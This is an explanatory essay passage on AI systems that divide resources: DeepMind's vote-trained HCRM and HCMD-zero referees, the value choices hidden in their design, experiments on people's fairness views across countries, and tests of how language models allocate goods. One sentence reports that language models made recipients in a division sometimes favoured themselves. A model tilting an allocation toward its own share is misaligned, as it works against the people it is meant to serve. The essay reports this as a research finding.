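The researchers also decided that no group would have a rich majority. If some had, the same training could have produced a very different rule. In the most unequal groups, where the three poorer players had 2 coins each, the Gini coefficient was 0.38, which Koster and colleagues compare with that of present-day Russia.

The design of the results screen was a less obvious choice. After each round under a referee, players saw the fund divided equally among the four of them, labelled "original project earnings". A second panel showed what each player had after the referee's changes. In the round where Ana gave 5 coins, Ben 4, Cleo 2 and Dan none, a libertarian referee would appear to take 4.4 coins from Dan and 1.2 from Cleo and give 3.6 to Ana and 2 to Ben.

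The screen could equally have started from what each player's coins had earned. An egalitarian referee would then appear to take 3.6 coins from Ana and 2 from Ben and give them to the others. The payouts would be the same, but the players might feel differently about them. Libertarians think people own what their investments earn, but the screen presented the opposite as the starting point.

We don't know how much the label mattered, because the researchers didn't compare different screens. It can't have helped the strict egalitarian rule much, since that rule lost clearly. It may have hurt the rule, because a referee who always left earnings unchanged might have seemed to be doing nothing. Players also rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian referee, which Koster and colleagues find odd.

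The researchers recruited the voters through crowdsourcing platforms in the UK and the US, so what Baum calls the question of standing, or whose views count, was decided mostly by convenience. They didn't record personal information. This protected the participants' privacy, but it means nobody can check whether, say, poorer participants voted differently, or adjust the result to match a country's population.

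### How the simulated players voted

The virtual players that trained HCRM voted by a formula. Let $R_i^A$ be player $i$'s payouts under referee A over ten rounds, added up and divided by the player's endowment. The probability that the player votes for A over B is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R_i^A-R_i^B)}}.$$

This curve gives 50% when the two referees pay equally well and approaches 0 or 100% as the gap grows. Training maximised the sum of the four probabilities.

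Moving one coin from Ana, whose endowment is 10, to Ben, whose endowment is 4, lowers her score by 0.1 and raises his by 0.25, so the summed score rises by 0.15. If all four players are undecided, this adds about 0.05 expected votes. A coin for Ben then counts two and a half times as much toward the referee's objective as a coin for Ana.

The referee's objective was therefore a social welfare function. The welfare weight on a coin for player $i$ is

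$$\frac{1.4\,p_i(1-p_i)}{e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is again the endowment. The weight is highest for people who have a small endowment and haven't made up their minds. Once Ben is 12 coins ahead under referee A, he is almost certain to vote for A, and one more coin for him adds only about 0.005 votes. A coin for Ana, if she is still undecided, adds 0.035. So the formula favours poor players up to a point and swing voters throughout.

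#### A finding or a norm?

Koster and colleagues report that, in pilot games, payout relative to endowment was the best predictor of how people voted. They chose the formula for that reason, not because they thought poorer players deserved more. A player's endowment is the same under both referees, so dividing by it can't change which referee the player prefers. It only makes a poorer player's vote more sensitive to each coin. That is a finding about voters, and further votes could refute it.

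Later votes gave it mixed support. In a statistical analysis of four contests between HCRM and a rival, relative payout reliably predicted votes in every one, and the researchers call it the strongest predictor throughout. But in the contests against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, their table shows a larger t-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, for the plain number of coins.

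The forecasts were also too uniform. The virtual players gave HCRM 51% to 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, whereas its share among real voters ranged from 43.5% in the most unequal groups to 64.5% in equal ones. Some of this error may come from poor predictions of contributions rather than votes. But the researchers found that HCRM won more votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules than payouts and contributions could explain, so real voters seem to have liked something about it that the virtual players could not take into account.

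The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. Suppose Ana contributes all 10 coins under referee A and gets 8.8 back each round, while under referee B she keeps all 10 and gets nothing from the fund. She ends up with more under B, but the formula makes her almost certain to vote for A. Training on such votes gives a referee extra reward for getting people to contribute, even when contributing leaves them worse off.

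Designers turn this finding into a norm when they train a referee to maximise votes. If Ben's vote responds more to a coin than Ana's does, that objective favours giving the coin to Ben. If rich players' votes had been more sensitive, the same objective would have favoured Ana. Ben's sensitivity doesn't show that he deserves the coin more, or that he needs it more, since a coin buys each of them the same amount outside the game.

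The designers didn't pick the extra weight for Ben, which came from how people vote, whereas a planner using a power mean picks $p$. But the designers did decide that sensitivity should affect the payouts, and a planner who wanted to count every coin equally could have used the same data without making payouts depend on sensitivity.

The votes may also be a poor measure of what people think is fair. After voting, players answered seven questions comparing the two referees. The best predictor of their vote, by a wide margin, was which referee they thought would leave them individually better off. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". A rule that wins such votes is largely a workable compromise between competing interests, which may be worth having even if nobody considers it just.

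In the experiment with simulated rational players, the researchers had those players vote by the same formula as the virtual humans, so that only their contributions differed. HCRM's win in that experiment therefore doesn't show that people vote as the formula predicts.

### Choosing the rivals

A referee can only win votes against another referee, so the designers had to choose an opponent. Koster and colleagues searched for one among the rules that their two-parameter formula can produce, which they call the "ideological manifold". The parameter $w$ sets how much a player's own contribution counts compared with the other players', and $v$ sets how far contributions are measured as fractions of the endowment.

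Their preprint lists the tournament results for nine of these rules, with $w$ and $v$ each set to 0, ½ or 1. The liberal egalitarian rule won, with 53.3% of the virtual players' votes against the libertarian rule and only 50.6% against an even mixture of the two.

The nine rules were weaker competition than they sound. Three of them have $w = 0$, so they pay people only for what others contribute. In the round with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, one of these three would pay Dan, who contributed nothing, 5.9 coins, more than anyone else. The nine also leave out the strict egalitarian rule, which needs $w = 1/4$, but including it probably wouldn't have changed the result, because it did so badly with real voters.

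The lack of cycles in the tournament is good evidence that majority voting can rank these rules for these virtual players, but not that majorities have consistent views about redistribution in general. No rule in the tournament depended on need or history, and none equalised the players' totals.

HCRM then trained against the winner, so it learned to beat that particular rule. A different opponent would have changed which players were undecided, and therefore whose coins most affected the vote, just as a political party's best platform depends on its opponent.

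Koster and colleagues present the choice of opponents as a safeguard. They write in the preprint that an election is a popularity contest, and that people keep some control over the system by specifying the competitors. This is a fair argument for human oversight, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method frees researchers from imposing their own values, because choosing the competitors is one way to impose them.

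### Learning with fewer assumptions

DeepMind's follow-up method from 2022 is the best test of how much these choices mattered. *HCMD-zero* claims to avoid designers' usual assumptions about how people behave, which existing rules are good, and what the mechanism should aim for.

Training began with a referee that divided money at random. In each of seven cycles, groups of four people played two ten-round games under the current referee and voted for the game they preferred. Since the referee was the same in both games, any difference came from how people played. The researchers used these data to update their models of how people contribute and vote, then trained the referee to win simulated elections against copies of itself. They recruited 1,656 people, at a total cost of about \$40,000.

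The new voting model was less restrictive in important ways. It used a single layer of weights to turn the endowments, contributions and payouts from a game into a score for each player. The layer could only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add the results, so it couldn't divide a payout by an endowment. If payouts went in as plain coins, as the description suggests, an extra coin had to raise Ana's score by as much as it would raise Ben's. The layer could also learn to give contributions a negative weight, which would account for the coins that players kept.

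Despite these changes, the method produced a rule much like HCRM, in which players who contribute less than a threshold get almost nothing. The new referee became harsher as it trained. When the richest player had 10 coins and contributed nothing, while the others had 8 and contributed 2 each, it gave the richest player about 17% of the fund after four cycles and about 6% after seven.

In a final test on new people, it won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule (p < 0.06). This narrowly misses the usual standard of p < 0.05, so the evidence that people preferred it is suggestive at best. The similarity between the two learned rules is more informative, because it suggests that HCRM's general shape didn't depend on dividing payouts by endowments or on training against a rule that researchers had picked.

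| Part of the design | HCRM | HCMD-zero |
|---|---|---|
| How simulated players vote | By payout divided by endowment | By weights learned from people's votes |
| Opponent in training | Liberal egalitarian rule | Copies of itself |
| Human data | 4,809 games | 1,242 games |
| Facts about players | Endowments and contributions | Same |
| Treatment of players | Same rule in every position | Same |
| Payouts | The whole fund, never negative | Same |
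| Final tests | One player with 10 coins, three with 2 to 10 | Same |

The comparison can't show how much the choices in the last four rows affect the learned rule, because both systems shared them. Neither system can consider history, for instance, so both will ignore it whether or not it matters. To measure the effect of these choices, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by training the same system in groups with three rich players and one poor one.

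The new voting model also had limits. Some voters may dislike a large gap between the richest and poorest players, whoever they are. A fixed set of weights can't represent that attitude, because the gap isn't a weighted sum of the payouts. If many people voted that way, the model could only approximate their views with something simpler.

*HCMD-zero* warns that real-world use of its method would involve trying unfinished rules on people, and that some of those rules may be harmful. It says that restricting the possible rules in advance may therefore be crucial. For a government setting taxes, this would mean that someone decides, before the system learns anything, which ways of treating people are unacceptable.

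### Why learning needs assumptions

Removing every assumption is impossible. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained why in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He used "bias" to mean anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another, apart from agreement with the examples seen so far. A bias in this sense doesn't have to be unfair.

Suppose a referee only has to decide whether Ana should get more than a quarter of the fund. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the players can contribute whole coins in 11 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,375 ways. If a learner considers every possible rule and is given the right answer in 1,374 of these cases, two rules still fit all those answers, and they give opposite answers in the last case. However many examples the learner has seen, they provide no basis for favouring either answer in a case it has not seen.

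Symmetry makes learning possible here. If it doesn't matter which of the three poorer players gave what, the 1,375 cases reduce to 385, and an answer in one case applies to others. A preference for smooth rules, under which small changes in contributions change payouts only a little, extends each answer to still more cases.

Mitchell's point shows that the designers of a learned allocator must build in some bias, meaning assumptions about how to treat cases they have no data on. It doesn't show that they need a theory of fairness that takes sides between libertarians and egalitarians. For example, a preference for smooth rules is also useful for predicting the weather, and people who share it can disagree about almost everything else. But in a system that divides money, this preference also means treating similar people similarly, which is a thin fairness principle.

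The assumptions matter most in situations the human data didn't cover. The referee network could be trained on as many simulated games as necessary, but the virtual players in those games had been trained only on human data. Koster and colleagues say that those data didn't include groups where the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins, and that training also exposed the virtual players to payouts unlike any that people had received. In those cases, the apparent preferences of voters came partly from the formula used to predict their votes.

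### Stating and checking the assumptions

Researchers who train voting rules have run into the same problem. An and Du describe early studies in which neural networks trained to predict election winners often behaved like the Borda count, even when they had been trained on other rules. The Borda count gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. A majority puts A first, but with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. A network trained to pick the majority's first choice could therefore pick B, even though nobody chose the Borda count.

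One response is to build an axiom into the network and prove that it holds. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) does this for two kinds of equal treatment. Anonymity means that swapping voters doesn't change the result, and neutrality means that swapping the candidates' labels only swaps their scores. The proof starts from a network $f$ that satisfies

$$f(PX,\,PAP^{T}) = P\,f(X,A),$$

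where $X$ describes the voters and candidates, $A$ records how they are connected, and $P$ puts them in a different order. In words, reordering what goes in only reorders what comes out. Both axioms then follow for every possible election, including ones unlike any in the training data.

DeepMind's referee is likewise guaranteed to treat players the same whichever seat they occupy. It has no equivalent guarantee of neutrality, which would require the game to present the possible divisions without favouring any of them. A screen that labels one division "original" favours that division, and no proof about the network would reveal this.

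Researchers can measure how often a trained rule breaks the axioms that designers can't build in. An and Du report an audit by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who found that networks could predict a voting rule's winners accurately and still violate the axioms that define the rule. This can happen because many axioms matter only in unusual cases, which a sample of ordinary elections may not include. Training on examples chosen to illustrate an axiom didn't reliably help. Penalising violations directly did, but could produce rules quite different from any that people had named and studied.

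An auditor could take the same approach to learned allocators, measuring how much Ana gains by passing coins to Dan, or how far payouts change when one player splits into two, as well as reporting how many votes HCRM won. An and Du also describe work that measures violations on the kinds of preferences people really have, and they suggest that trained rules can do better by this standard than traditional ones. But an auditor still has to decide which population to test and which violations are serious, and those decisions are partly about fairness.

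#### Making the weights visible

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a similar problem in AI systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of options. The standard method pools everyone's choices without recording who made them. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting system affects people's average welfare exactly as if it answered each question by randomly picking one of the people who supplied the data and following that person's choice. (The main assumptions are that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, and that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.) Each person's influence then depends on how often they appear in the data, so recruiting the participants already determines how much weight each person gets.

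They also show that when designers guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, the best system that respects the guarantee maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The three policies for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan roughly illustrate this. A planner who maximises the total would choose policy A (20, 4, 4 and 4 coins). If the planner guarantees everyone 6 coins, the best remaining policy is B (10, 6, 6 and 6). A planner who made no guarantee but counted each coin for Ben, Cleo and Dan twice would also choose B.

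This result is useful in the dispute over protecting minorities because critics can translate a guarantee into weights and ask whether they accept them. The researchers tested such guarantees on data from 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Without a guarantee, some people did worse than they would have if the system had chosen at random. Guarantees prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

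Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and guarantees "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They argue that pooling people's choices already sets weights without people being told, whereas their method makes the consequences explicit, so that people can contest them. They leave it to others to answer who should set the weights. An and Du list that question as an open problem, along with who should choose the axioms for a learned voting rule.

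## Which fairness views people hold and which ones language models apply

If most people agreed about what is fair, it would matter less who sets the weights, because a system could learn the shared view from almost any group. Economists have run experiments that help show whether such a view exists, and some of these experiments use the same three principles as DeepMind's investment game.

### Students dividing what they earned

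In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, then about \$50. They randomly assigned each student a rate of return that would either double or quadruple the student's investments. Each student put 0, 100 or 200 kroner into each of two games with different partners and kept the rest. Each partner then saw what the other had invested and earned, and proposed a division of their combined income. The researchers picked one game and one of its two proposals at random and paid the students accordingly.

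Suppose Ana invests 200 kroner that quadruple and Ben invests 100 that double, so that she earns 800 and he earns 200. A strict egalitarian would give them 500 each, and a libertarian would let them keep 800 and 200. A liberal egalitarian holds them responsible for what they invested but not for their rate of return, which would give Ana 667 and Ben 333. (Everyone started with the same 300 kroner, so dividing by the amount invested is the same as dividing by the fraction of the endowment invested.)

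The proposals don't directly reveal which principle a student held, because most students also wanted money. The average offer was 27% of the total, and 31% of offers left the partner with nothing. If Ana proposes to keep 800, she may be a libertarian who thinks it is hers, or a strict egalitarian who takes 300 more than she thinks fair. To separate the two motives, Cappelen and colleagues assumed that, apart from some random variation, students keep the amount $y$ that maximises

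$$V = \gamma y - \beta\,\frac{(y-m)^2}{2X},$$

where $X$ is the total, $m$ is what the student considers their own fair share, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the weights on money and fairness. The best choice is $y = m + \gamma X/\beta$, which is the fair share plus a fixed fraction of the total. If Ana is a strict egalitarian who takes an extra 30%, she will also keep 80% when her partner has invested and earned exactly as much as she has. If she is a libertarian who takes nothing extra, she will offer that partner half.

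The researchers estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. Leaving out any of the three principles made the model fit much worse, while changing its other details moved the shares by only a few percentage points. But in a group of 96, the gap between the two largest shares is about five students, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that all three views were present than that any one was the most common. The students were similar in age and education, so a whole society may well disagree more.

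A system that learned only the average offer would learn nothing about which of the three principles people held. Whatever share of the total Ana thinks is fair for her, she must think the rest is fair for Ben, so each principle recommends offering half on average across the two partners.

### Judges with no stake

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-interest by asking people to divide other people's money. Cappelen and colleagues chose not to do this in 2007 because they worried that people with nothing at stake don't have to show that they would act on their principles, so the wording of a question may easily sway them. Later experiments partly addressed this worry by using "impartial spectators", who gain and lose nothing but whose decisions determine what real workers earn. Unlike a spectator, someone behind a veil of ignorance will end up in one of the positions affected by their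 decision.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each spectator decided what to pay two online workers who had done the same task. One worker started with \$6 and the other with nothing. The researchers randomly gave each spectator one of three situations:

- luck: a lottery had decided who got the \$6;
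- merit: the more productive worker had got the \$6;
- efficiency: a lottery had decided, and each dollar that the poorer worker received would cost the other worker two.

The researchers told spectators that the workers hadn't known the pay in advance and wouldn't learn how much they had earned, so spectators had no reason to worry about disappointing them. Spectators also knew exactly what had caused the inequality and what it would cost to remove it. When researchers instead infer principles from past policy, they may mistake an official's false belief about such things for a value.

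Almås and colleagues measured the inequality that spectators left in place by dividing the gap between the two workers' final incomes by their total income. The result is 1 if one worker gets everything and 0 if both get the same. The average was 0.43 for Americans and 0.24 for Norwegians. In both countries, conservatives accepted more inequality than other people, but this difference was smaller than the difference between the countries.

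A later review, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), reports that spectators accepted more inequality when it came from merit instead of luck, by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Making redistribution costly, so that dividing the money equally destroyed a third of it, had no significant effect on Americans and only a weak one on Norwegians.

These choices don't fit the simplest objectives for a planner. A planner who maximised the total would never redistribute in the efficiency situation. One who maximised a power mean with $p$ below 1 would divide the \$6 equally under both luck and merit, because a power mean depends only on what people end up with. Many spectators cared about how the inequality had arisen, so a system would need that information to reproduce their choices.

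#### Counting the types

Each spectator made only one choice, so Almås and colleagues had to compare the groups to estimate how common each view was. They counted people who divided the money equally under merit as egalitarians, and people who left everything with the lottery winner under luck as libertarians. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck. To estimate their share, the researchers took the percentage who gave more to the better worker under merit and subtracted the percentage who gave more to the lucky worker under luck. For example, if these were 80% and 40%, 40% would be meritocrats.

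By this method, meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians. Libertarians were more common among Americans and egalitarians among Norwegians. About 87% of all spectators fitted one of the three types.

These labels describe people's views only loosely. A meritocrat in this experiment needn't be a liberal egalitarian, because productivity depends on talent as well as effort, and liberal egalitarians such as Dworkin count talent as luck. A "libertarian" might think that lottery winners own their winnings, or might just feel that a stranger shouldn't interfere. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, also find that most people take intermediate positions, with fewer who are strictly egalitarian or libertarian. They report that unpaid survey questions gave nearly the same results as paid choices, and that people's views were stable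 over time. This makes it less likely that spectators answer as they do only because they have nothing at stake.

Disagreement also makes it risky to train a system on the average choice. Across the three situations, American spectators gave the worker who started with nothing an average of 29.2% of the money. But 42.3% of them divided it equally and 32.4% didn't redistribute at all, so a system that reproduced the average would choose a compromise that few of them chose. If it followed the most common choice instead, it would divide the money equally and ignore the third who didn't redistribute.

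### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the spectator experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The survey took place in 2018, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. Across the world, the source of inequality mattered substantially more to participants than the cost of redistribution. People in different countries disagreed mainly about whether inequality from luck is fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but the libertarian and egalitarian views had substantial support in many countries.

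Spectators in Norway accepted the least inequality and those in China the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* The libertarian view was most common in China and India, and AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people there opposed redistributing what someone had gained by luck. A follow-up study with children suggests these views form early. Five-year-olds in China accepted almost as much inequality from luck as Chinese adults did, while Norwegian children accepted almost none.

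Some of this difference may come from how people understand luck. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that people in some cultures believe everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who believes this may not see a lottery as arbitrary, and so may reject the premise of the experiment.

If a system is meant to serve the whole world, its designers' choice of sample could decide whether lottery winners have to share. Because of their populations, China and India would have a large influence if every person counted equally, but much less if each of the 60 countries in the study counted equally. DeepMind trained and tested its 2022 referee on people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Both belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries where the difference between luck and merit seems to matter more than elsewhere, according to a review by Almås and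 colleagues.

People who share a principle can also disagree about policy because they disagree about the facts. Two meritocrats will want different taxes if one thinks high incomes come from hard work and the other thinks they come from luck. Worldwide, people believed that luck played a greater role than merit, though the review finds signs that these beliefs are self-serving. A learned allocator with good data might help to settle how much of a person's income is due to luck, but it couldn't use the same data to settle whether the person should keep that money.

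### Voters with money at stake

In DeepMind's 2022 experiments, the winning referee would divide the voters' own money, so the voters weren't impartial spectators. Their own expected gain was by far the best predictor of their votes. Koster and colleagues report that answers to five other survey questions, including which referee would be fairer, also predicted votes, and that only answers to the question about leniency did not.

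It is hard to tell how much fairness influenced votes independently of self-interest, because players answered the questions after voting, and people often persuade themselves that what benefits them is fair. But a self-interested vote can express a sincere moral judgement. Ben, who has only 4 coins, may earn more under the liberal egalitarian rule and also believe it is right.

The most informative votes would come from players who thought one referee fairer but expected to earn more under the other. The researchers asked every player about both fairness and expected earnings, so they could check how these players voted. They could also show recorded games to impartial spectators and ask them to choose between the referees. If most spectators chose HCRM, that would be better evidence that they found it fair, because they would have no money at stake.

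People's self-interested choices can be a misleading guide to what they think is fair. The Norwegian students offered their partners an average of 27% of the total, although all three principles recommend an average of 50%. If the researchers had assumed that students offered what they thought was fair, they would have underestimated what students thought they owed their partners by almost half.

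A defender of Democratic AI can reply that it is legitimate to aggregate people's interests. Citizens don't have to prove that they voted on principle, and a redistribution rule that ignored what people wanted for themselves would be strange. People may also know more about what is good for them than about theories of justice.

This is a good reply, but it changes what we can conclude from the votes. A majority for HCRM would be some evidence that it is fair if players were judging fairness. But if they were pursuing their own interests, the majority shows only that more people expected to gain from HCRM than from its rival. We would still need a fairness principle to explain why the number of people who gain should decide the matter, instead of how much they gain or how badly they need it.

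### Language models asked to divide goods

A language model can allocate resources without special training. The designers of language-model tax planners wrote an objective into the prompt, but a user can simply describe some people and ask for a fair division. The model then has to apply some idea of fairness that the user hasn't specified.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used ten problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study, and put each problem to each model 100 times. One of the problems has three people, three indivisible items and 5 units of money. With names added, the people value the items as follows:

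| Person | Bicycle | Guitar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cleo | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose Ana gets the bicycle, Ben the guitar and Cleo the camera. Their items are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. If Ben also gets the money, everyone has 45, which is both the most equal division and the best for whoever is worst off. But Cleo values the bicycle at 50, so she would envy Ana. Giving the money to Cleo instead removes her envy but leaves Ben with 40. The total is largest only if Cleo gets both the bicycle and the camera, which leaves Ana with no item.

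Among people, 55.1% proposed the equal division and 12.7% proposed the envy-free division. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. Of the four models, only Gemini proposed the envy-free division, in 4% of its answers.

The gap is similar when the ten problems are combined. The table lists each group's most common type of answer. A division is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing.

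| Who answered | Most frequent type of answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Perfectly equal value for everyone | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | Efficient | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Efficient | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Greatest total value | 30.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No envy | 19% |

Even the most frequent types made up less than a third of the answers, so no model followed one principle throughout. Each type in the table includes only answers that had none of the other properties the researchers tracked, except that a division with the greatest total value is always efficient too. If we count all divisions without envy, including those with other properties, they made up 51.1% of Claude's answers and 43.8% of people's. Claude often avoided envy by giving each person the item they valued most and leaving the rest unallocated. All four models favoured the worst-off person mainly when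 this was compatible with avoiding envy.

#### Values or arithmetic?

The models may have failed to propose equal divisions because they couldn't find them. A problem often has only one equal division, which takes some searching to find. The models' explanations describe a simpler method of handing out items one at a time to people who value them highly. The explanations also contain mistakes, such as wrong comparisons between numbers.

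Hosseini and Khanna tested this by giving the models a menu of ready-made divisions for five problems. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of its answers to every problem, and Claude chose it in more than 70% of its answers overall. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2% of the time. Poor searching therefore probably explains much of the gap between human choices and those of GPT-4o and Claude. It can't have been the whole explanation for Gemini and Llama, because the equal division was on their menu. Newer models may search better, so we can't infer from these results what they would propose.

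Matching human choices more closely isn't always an improvement. In one of the five problems, which the researchers designed themselves, an equal division is worth 35 to each of two people, while an unequal one is worth 45 to one and 40 to the other. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake might still choose the equal division, but both people would be better off with the unequal one.

#### The wording of the request

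Unless the researchers explicitly asked for fairness, the models tended to maximise total value. In the bicycle problem, this would leave Ana with at most 5 units of money. An official who forgot to write "fair" in the prompt could therefore change who gets what without meaning to choose a principle.

The models didn't reliably follow a particular fairness principle when prompted to. When GPT-4o was told in the prompt that it cared about minimising inequality, it proposed the most equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other models did much worse. Telling the models what share of people had chosen each option changed every model's most frequent choice. The order of the items or people in the prompt could also affect the answers.

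The researchers also made the model one of the recipients. It then sometimes favoured itself and sometimes gave up value to benefit the others. People in the original study showed no significant change when they had a share in the outcome.

The comparison with people isn't exact, because people answered all ten problems in one questionnaire and the models saw one problem at a time. The problems also leave out contribution and luck, since nobody had earned the items, so they don't test whether a model would give Dan a share of a fund he hadn't paid into or treat a lottery winner differently from a better worker.

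### One model in many offices

If many public bodies used the same model, the view of fairness it applies could spread without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose Dan applies to five charities, and each independently has a 30% chance of turning him down. The chance that all five turn him down is about 0.2%. If all five relied on one model that always gave the same answer about Dan, that chance would be 30%. Each charity would still turn down 30% of applicants like him, so a charity that checked only its own records would see nothing unusual.

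Disagreement between officials also helps people notice that a decision rests on a principle they could dispute. If one office makes lottery winners share and another doesn't, someone who loses out can point to the difference and ask for a reason. If every office used the same model, they might all give the same answer, and people could mistake this consistency for fairness. Hosseini and Khanna found that models' explanations of their answers often misused the definitions of fairness principles, so reading the explanations might not help people identify the principle behind a decision.

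So far this is a fear about what could happen. The experiments show that four models differed from people, and from one another, on small invented problems. They don't show that public bodies have handed such decisions to language models, that officials accept what a model proposes, or that one view of fairness is replacing others. The results count against the simplest version of the fear, that all public bodies would come to divide things the same way, because bodies that used different models or prompts might get quite different divisions. In that case, Dan's share could depend on which product an office had bought and how someone had worded the request. The risk of uniformity is greatest when many bodies buy the same product with the same built-in instructions.

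#### What an audit could detect

An auditor can run the spectator experiment on a model. The auditor describes two workers, one with \$6 and one with nothing, then changes only the sentence that explains why. Other single changes would test for other principles:

| What the auditor changes | What different payouts would show |
|---|---|
| Whether a lottery or performance decided the earnings | The model distinguishes luck from merit |
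| How much money a transfer destroys | It gives up some equality to protect the total |
| A person's endowment, with the contribution fixed | It takes unequal starting points into account |
| The recipients' names or their order | It responds to details that should be irrelevant |
| "A fair division" to "a division" | The wording of the request affects the principle |

The auditor has to run each version many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model divides equally about half the time, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between two versions could easily be chance with 100 runs of each. With 400 runs, that margin falls to about 7 points. Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only when features are combined, such as a model that penalises low contributions only from people with small endowments.

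Tests on one office's model can reveal which principle it applies, but not whether that principle is spreading to other offices. To find that out, an auditor would have to give the same cases to several offices and compare the results with decisions officials made before the offices adopted the model. A shared model would be a likely cause if the offices agreed much more than before and the same kinds of people kept losing. Auditors could make this comparison only if the offices kept their old decisions and disclosed which models and prompts they used.
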